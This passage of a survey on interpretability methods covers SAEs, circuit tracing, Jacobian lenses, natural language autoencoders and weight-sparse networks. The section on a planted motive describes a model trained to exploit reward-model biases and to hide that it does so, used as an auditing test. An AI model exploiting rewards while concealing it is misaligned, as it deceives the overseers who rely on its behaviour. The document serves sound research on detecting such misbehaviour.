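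This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about SAEs. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping latents, and the plane they found this way in layer 8 of Mistral also worked in layer 6, whereas a circle fitted directly to layer 8 had practically no effect there. But someone who reads the latents one by one could label each correctly and still miss the order of the days, which the calculation depends on. The definition is also purely statistical. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable features of this type.

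They also saw the activation for "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this kind of evidence with 49,678 natural excerpts that end in a weekday. Earlier words might shift every weekday's activation in the same way, without any movement around the circle. To tell the two explanations apart, the study keeps the earlier words fixed and replaces the final word with each of the seven days.

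### What the dictionary leaves out

No SAE reproduces activations exactly. Researchers often measure the effect of this error by the loss recovered. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, record how much worse the model predicts text, and compare this with the effect of replacing the activation with zeros. In Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, the error falls slowly as the dictionary grows.

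| Latents | Average squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, lowered the error by 0.50, while the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, lowered it by 0.07. Even recovering 98% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing a layer of the residual stream is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing does enormous damage. If the model's normal loss were 3 and zeroing raised it to 13, recovering 98% would mean a loss of 3.2.

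Any account built from latents leaves a remainder, x − x̂. Chanin and colleagues add it back during their experiments to keep the model's output unchanged, which means that an unlabelled part is always present. A circuit made only of latents can fail the completeness test because the remainder contains parts it needs. The average error is a poor guide to what is missing. The "make sure" latent shows that whole features can be absent, and if the dictionary missed a feature that appears once in a million tokens, the average would hardly change.

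### Better autoencoders, or a less demanding goal

Some researchers think the instability can be fixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) explain theoretically why different runs disagree and make small changes to the architecture and training of a TopK SAE. They report better stability and lower reconstruction error. They also show that their learned dictionaries approximately satisfy a condition from signal processing under which the sparse values are nearly unique. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* instead builds SAEs from latents that recur across several runs, and stability and reconstruction improved together.

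Stability across runs would answer the objection about random starts, but a stable latent can still be the wrong unit. Absorption follows from the sparsity objective, so every run could make the same mistake, and the random-network control doesn't depend on runs disagreeing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. How an SAE represents such features then depends on its sparsity penalty and not on the network.

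The other reply is to accept that a dictionary isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Williams and colleagues similarly hold that the best way to divide up a network depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a topic, for example, needs one direction that works, even if another run would have found a different one.

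Many researchers originally turned to SAEs hoping to list every feature in a model and so check claims such as "this model will never lie". To check such a claim, they would have to know that no relevant feature was in the part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct, absorbed into other latents, or missing from that particular training run.

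## Case studies of production language models

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a network, but they do not show how the network computes one feature from others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method for tracing these computations on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

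### How circuit tracing builds a graph

The first step is to replace the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it is given. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary of which only a few entries are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues call these entries features, although the doubts about SAE latents apply to them too.

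They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates y(ℓ), the MLP layer's true output. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

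When the transcoder replaces every MLP layer, small errors accumulate across layers. In an 18-layer research model, the best substitute network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not raise the figure. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, where the transcoder's reconstruction error was about twice as large (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

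Agreement of 50% is too low for explaining particular answers, so the researchers adjust the substitute network to each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference y − ŷ as a constant, called the error term. They also keep the attention weights and the residual stream's scaling factors at their values from the original run. The adjusted network then gives exactly the original output. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two networks work the same way.

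If the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is linear in the vectors it reads. One feature's effect on another is then its activation times a fixed weight, and the input to each feature is the sum of these effects. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4. A Texas feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3, and a feature for naming capitals with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2. Their total of 5 exceeds the threshold, though neither contribution would alone.

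An attribution graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and edges for the contributions of one node to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output, usually about a tenth of them. This lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

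### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could identify the state first and then retrieve its capital. In the attribution graph for this prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the step of identifying the state.

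Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, then tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming group, while inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming group but hardly affected the Texas features. Accordingly, the model named other state capitals when the Dallas features were inhibited, and gave words that were not capitals when the capital-naming group was inhibited.

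In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. When they changed Dallas to Oakland in the prompt, the graph contained California features where the Texas features had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much like an interchange intervention on an algorithm whose intermediate value is the state. The swap would not have affected a memorised link from Dallas straight to Austin. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate the features for some places that were not US states much more strongly, possibly because those places fit less naturally into this mechanism.

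The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph and do not help confirm it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which this problem does not affect.

### Addition along parallel paths

Labels are easier to check for addition because researchers can list every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. For 36 + 59, the graph divides into parallel paths. One path deals only with the last digits: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other paths represent the size of the numbers at different levels of precision and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The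 correct answer, 95, is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. The graph contains no such sequence. The model could have learned this description from people's written explanations, which need not match how it calculates.

The network has to detect particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, before it can detect a sum. Before the threshold, a feature's input is the total of separate contributions from each number. If f(a, b) is that total, then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

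Reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate near 92 intact. The model then answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly predicted which path each intervention would disrupt, but it did not reliably predict the wrong answer.

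Even this small calculation can be described in more than one way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by waves with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, as in the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, but some features do not fit it, including one for numbers that begin with 95.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

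To test the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's calculated influence on another with the effect of ablating it in the original 18-layer model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change to the activations in the adjusted substitute and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with each layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The graphs are therefore more reliable about a feature's immediate effects than about long chains of effects.

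The cross-layer design may also make graphs less faithful to the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with first-layer features that write directly to later layers. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model also relies on that interaction, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

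Fixed attention weights cause some of the clearest failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph omits the interesting step, in which induction heads find the earlier "Aunt" and attend to the token after it. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to the predicted one. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

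Error terms can also make up much of a graph. When the team used a deliberately garbled prompt to ask Haiku for malware, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal. Sometimes inactive features explain the behavior. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. These suppressed features are missing from the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found them by comparing that graph with one for a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

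Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes and say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

### What a single prompt can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". One well-tested example can show that a mechanism occurs in a model, and it can refute a claim that the model never does something. In one case, Haiku prepared for the last word of a rhyming line before writing the line, even though it produces one word at a time. It continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the last word changed, but only if they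 intervened at the line break.

Contrary to expectation, the model planned a rhyme in this case, but it may not always do so. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words, and the graph does not show which.

The Dallas case has the same limits. It gives strong evidence that a representation of the state influenced this answer, but it does not show how often the model answers geography questions in two steps or how it would handle a differently worded one. Rai and colleagues found that most of the circuits they compared in GPT-2 and larger models did not transfer in both directions between variants of a task, which is a reason for caution here.

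Repeating the analysis on many prompts is hard because the same function may involve different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher can group the features by hand under the label "say 'during'", but the claim that one mechanism produces all twelve answers then depends partly on that grouping.

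A single attribution graph cannot show that a mechanism is absent. The mechanism may be in an error term rather than in the labelled features, and the graph does not include changes in attention. A graph that shows no deceptive step would therefore be weak evidence that the answer was honest.

### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. Two later methods from Anthropic turn an activation directly into words. They make it easier to look at many activations, but they don't show how the model computed them.

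*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion into logits to an activation from an earlier layer. This works poorly in early layers because the model may represent the same information differently there. The Jacobian lens improves on it by first estimating how the activation changes on its way to the end of the network.

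A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For a layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is its final value at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions in a thousand texts. To read an activation h, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales it, applies the model's usual conversion into logits and looks at the top words.

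The lens averages over texts, so it shows what an activation tends to make the model output, which can differ from the activation's effect in a particular text. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "Texas" by 3 in one text, by 1 in another and not at all in a third. The average is 1.33, so the lens associates the direction with "Texas" even in the third text.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but as it counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lens listed the next word of the output instead.

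Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to one direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by combining a small number of these directions with positive weights. The limit on the number of directions is essential because there are more words than dimensions, so without it the J-space might include every activation.

The researchers argue that the J-space works like a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes share a small amount of information. They take no position on whether this involves subjective experience. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but did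 worse on complex internal reasoning.

These interventions are better evidence than the word lists. The lens ranks the vocabulary for any activation, so it always produces a top word, even if the activation represents nothing a word could express. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues also consider the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because its basic version covers only single-token concepts.

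Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. The original lens averages derivatives across positions in the thousand texts, and some of these derivatives are very noisy. The new method groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out spurious words. In the team's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, but the team asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

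### Descriptions in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation as AR(z). Training minimises the average of

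‖h − AR(z)‖².

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover it.

The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first, so the team started with supervised training. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text that had produced each activation and asked it to guess what a model reading that text would be processing. After training on these guesses, the two copies could typically reconstruct 30–40% of the variance in activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser when the reconstruction was accurate, raised this to 60–80%.

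On the carrot poem, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this affected what the model wrote, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled.

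### Whether the descriptions are invented

A fluent description can be wrong. One description of the carrot poem quoted a line about a white jacket, but the text had no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box. They cannot determine which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, and the verbaliser might infer things that the activation does not contain. An SAE or a probe is less able to do this because it applies only a simple operation to the activation.

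The problem remains even when reconstruction is accurate. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early and middle layers, so a description that merely repeated the original text would help it rebuild the activation. The team did find some verbatim quotation. Quotation cannot explain all of the reconstruction accuracy, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. But a description could still score well by summarising the text and adding invented claims about the model's reasoning.

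The two copies might also develop a private code, in which the descriptions mean something different from what people read in them. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also checked claims about the input, which can be compared with the actual text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These checks concern what the text contained,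 and the results may not hold for claims about what the model was doing with it.

For claims of the second kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on other methods. In one test, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem.

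In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Editing descriptions also gives causal evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect. This is a better test than the poem because the edited words do not name the desired output. But the original behaviour was fragile,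 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### The search for a planted motive

Readers of Anthropic's 2025 work asked for tests in which someone knows the right answer in advance. One commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the circuit-tracing papers, suggested difficult "auditing games", in which researchers plant a motive in a model and an investigator tries to discover it.

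Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it did so. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models prefer this. An AI investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that Haiku's odd habits came from exploiting known biases of reward models.

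Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a game that Anthropic describes as a toy model of misalignment. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The result does not fully answer the objection about invented descriptions. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights already contained information about the fictional study. It might have detected one of the habits in an activation and added the connection to reward models from its weights. This may not matter to an auditor, because the information is correct either way, but it matters for explanation, because the description would then mix the activation's content with information from the verbaliser's weights.

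The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms for reward-model bias, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through never did, although it often mentioned particular habits. The benefit also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they had only the pretraining documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help further. When they had data from all stages of training, they searched mainly in the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate.

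## Networks trained to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them. Transcoders and natural language autoencoders, by contrast, are separate networks trained to describe an existing network without changing it.

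### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. All the weights were in use at the start, and the number allowed to be nonzero fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training discourages it. The team also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

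To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes. It looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

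Gao and colleagues also pruned an ordinary dense model, which had no limit on its number of nonzero weights and predicted code about as well as the sparse one. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

### Closing a quotation mark

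In one task, the code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In an early MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron to attend to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. The sign of that value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

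The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so their labels are exact only for this task.

A second circuit made it possible to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close one list or two nested ones, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because nobody had used these inputs to find the circuit.

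### A stricter average, and its limits

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing every node outside the circuit at its average activation over the whole training distribution. Wang and colleagues had instead averaged over sentences from the same template, which preserved the information that a name should come next. Gao and colleagues' average covers all kinds of code and contains almost nothing specific to the task, so the circuit has to supply whatever the task needs.

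Patching between paired prompts can hide even more gaps in a circuit, as Miller and colleagues showed with token positions. In another of the code tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit could pass the test without the part that copies the name to where the model needs it.

In his 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares the indirect-object circuit's 26 attention heads, which have 64 channels each, to the half-dozen channels and neurons that now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team built new models to be interpretable while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

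Even the stricter average is a weaker test than full causal scrubbing, because it holds irrelevant nodes constant instead of giving them varying activations from random inputs. In early experiments, the team found that using random activations made the test much harder to pass. The circuits also did not always work when the team swapped activations that supposedly had the same meaning. When the team limited each node to two values, only some circuits still worked.

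Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because the fastest parts of a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers and run no faster when some of those numbers are zeros scattered through the block. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

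### Reading weights outside the chosen circuits

Gao's essay acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how interpretable single weights are. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such tokens. Zeroing one weight, for example, affected predictions at the words "import" and "from".

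To score a program, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the program applied. To pass, this had to reverse at least 75% of the rise in loss caused by removing the weight. For example, a program just passed if removal raised the loss by 0.0004 and restoring the weight at those places cut the rise to 0.0001. Restoring the weight everywhere else instead had to reverse no more than 25% of the rise, and the program could apply to at most half of all tokens.

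On repeated tests with new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind. Some may depend on meaning or distant context, which these programs could not express. A successful description also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

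### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) raised a more serious problem. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But he could also prune a model to do the nonsensical task of continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

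Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. In one, a head attended equally to every token, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name. In another test, Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits simply chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both people had the same gender, these circuits were wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

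These results concern pruning, not sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, though he thinks averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues found that ablating their circuits severely harmed the full model's performance. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role before and after pruning.

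### Bridges to dense models

Most models in use are dense, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixtures of the two models, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

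If the bridges work, a researcher can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. The team tried this with two hand-picked nodes and a four-layer dense model. Switching the quote-type node from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Changing a node that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

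The bridges therefore revealed directions that can steer the dense model. This does not show that the dense model computes with the sparse model's circuit, since it could use the same information in a different way. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still calls the work on dense models preliminary. Gao suggests building bridges for only a narrow range of inputs, which would take less compute than imitating a whole model.

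### Splitting the weights of an existing network

Parameter decomposition needs no new model. It splits the weights of an existing network into pieces, of which each input should need only a few. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Given an activation x, piece c contributes (v_c · x)u_c. It reads along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c.

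The same matrix can be split into such pieces in many ways. The two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, can be split into one piece that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), or into pieces along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the network's activations always point along (1, 1) or (1, −1), parameter decomposition would select the second split, because it uses only one piece for each input while the first uses both.

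Two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), differ from the 2026 method mainly in how they decide which pieces an input needs. SPD trains a second network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, so a piece with importance 1 stays at full strength and one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Parameter decomposition methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that used superposition.

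The random numbers guard against cancellation. Suppose one piece raises the right answer's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the answer. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggests that pruning takes advantage of the same cancellation when it removes everything outside a circuit at once.

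Random choices can still miss the combinations that damage the output most, so Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that uses gradients to find them. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed 205 of them for a typical token.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of its training compute at which the original model had this loss |
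|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces together reproduce the model well, but the few that supposedly matter for each token predict text only as well as the original model did early in training. The decomposition also fails when an adversary has enough steps to optimise the damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, and according to the comment on Drori's post, an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. It remains unclear how strong an attack a good decomposition should survive.

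### Larger models in 2026

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a judge model four examples that activated one piece and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD, the judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. With ASPD, their own method, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

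Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. VPD scores a piece by its effect on the model's final output, which in a deep network is many layers away. ASPD requires the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix being split, and ties each piece to a feature from a sparse dictionary trained at the same time. They then split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found pieces that matched known steps of the indirect-object circuit. Removing two pieces from the weights of an S-inhibition head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern.

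ASPD omits VPD's training against ablations, which had mixed or negative effects in the team's tests. ASPD's pieces are easier to label, but its training doesn't test whether the unused ones can be removed in any combination. A dictionary feature determines when each piece is active, so the doubts about SAE latents also apply to ASPD.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that VPD trained on the final output did not reproduce individual matrices accurately enough for their comparison. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but they reached this result independently. Yan and colleagues replace a matrix W with a product AB, in which most entries of A and B are zero. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, much as in a weight-sparse transformer, but without training a new model.

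At equal accuracy, fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data that transcoders and other trained baselines needed, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections. The team replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, but small errors accumulated across layers, so they had to train the remaining nonzero values further. They replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tried, so the circuits they found there cover a single step of the computation.

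## Explaining a network by how it was trained

Gao and colleagues altered training so that the finished network would be easier to read. Developmental interpretability instead studies how a network's structure forms during ordinary training. The finished mechanism explains how the network works, and its training may explain why it has that mechanism rather than another. Studying training may also help researchers tell which of the structures they find in the network are real.

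Some explanations already depend on a network's training history, such as Cammarata's account of how a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "do it yourself".

### The argument from evolution

Naomi Saphra, who later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, argued for studying training in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The evolutionary explanation for a cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest is that the cuckoo tricks that bird into raising its chick. For centuries, Europeans believed instead that the bird was honoured to have a guest. Saphra thinks that researchers who look only at a finished network can be misled in a similar way. A pattern in the network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that was never useful.

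She gives an example from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random starts and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in different regions of weight space, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checking earlier copies showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some other models did move to a better cluster.

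An obvious objection is that how a network came about and how it works are separate questions. A network's output depends only on its input and its current weights, so if two different training runs ended with identical weights, the two networks would compute everything in the same way. Saphra accepts much of this, granting in The Gradient that people knew what eyes and hearts do long before they knew about evolution, and that causal claims need interventions.

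The objection shows that a network's training history is not part of its mechanism, but the history can still be evidence about that mechanism. Sutter and colleagues used it this way when they showed that a non-linear map fitted a Pythia model even before the model had begun to learn the task, which a test of the finished model alone could not have shown.

### Watching structure form

In the best-known observation of this type, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and in-context learning appear together in a short window of training. The timing suggests a connection, but other things may also change in that window.

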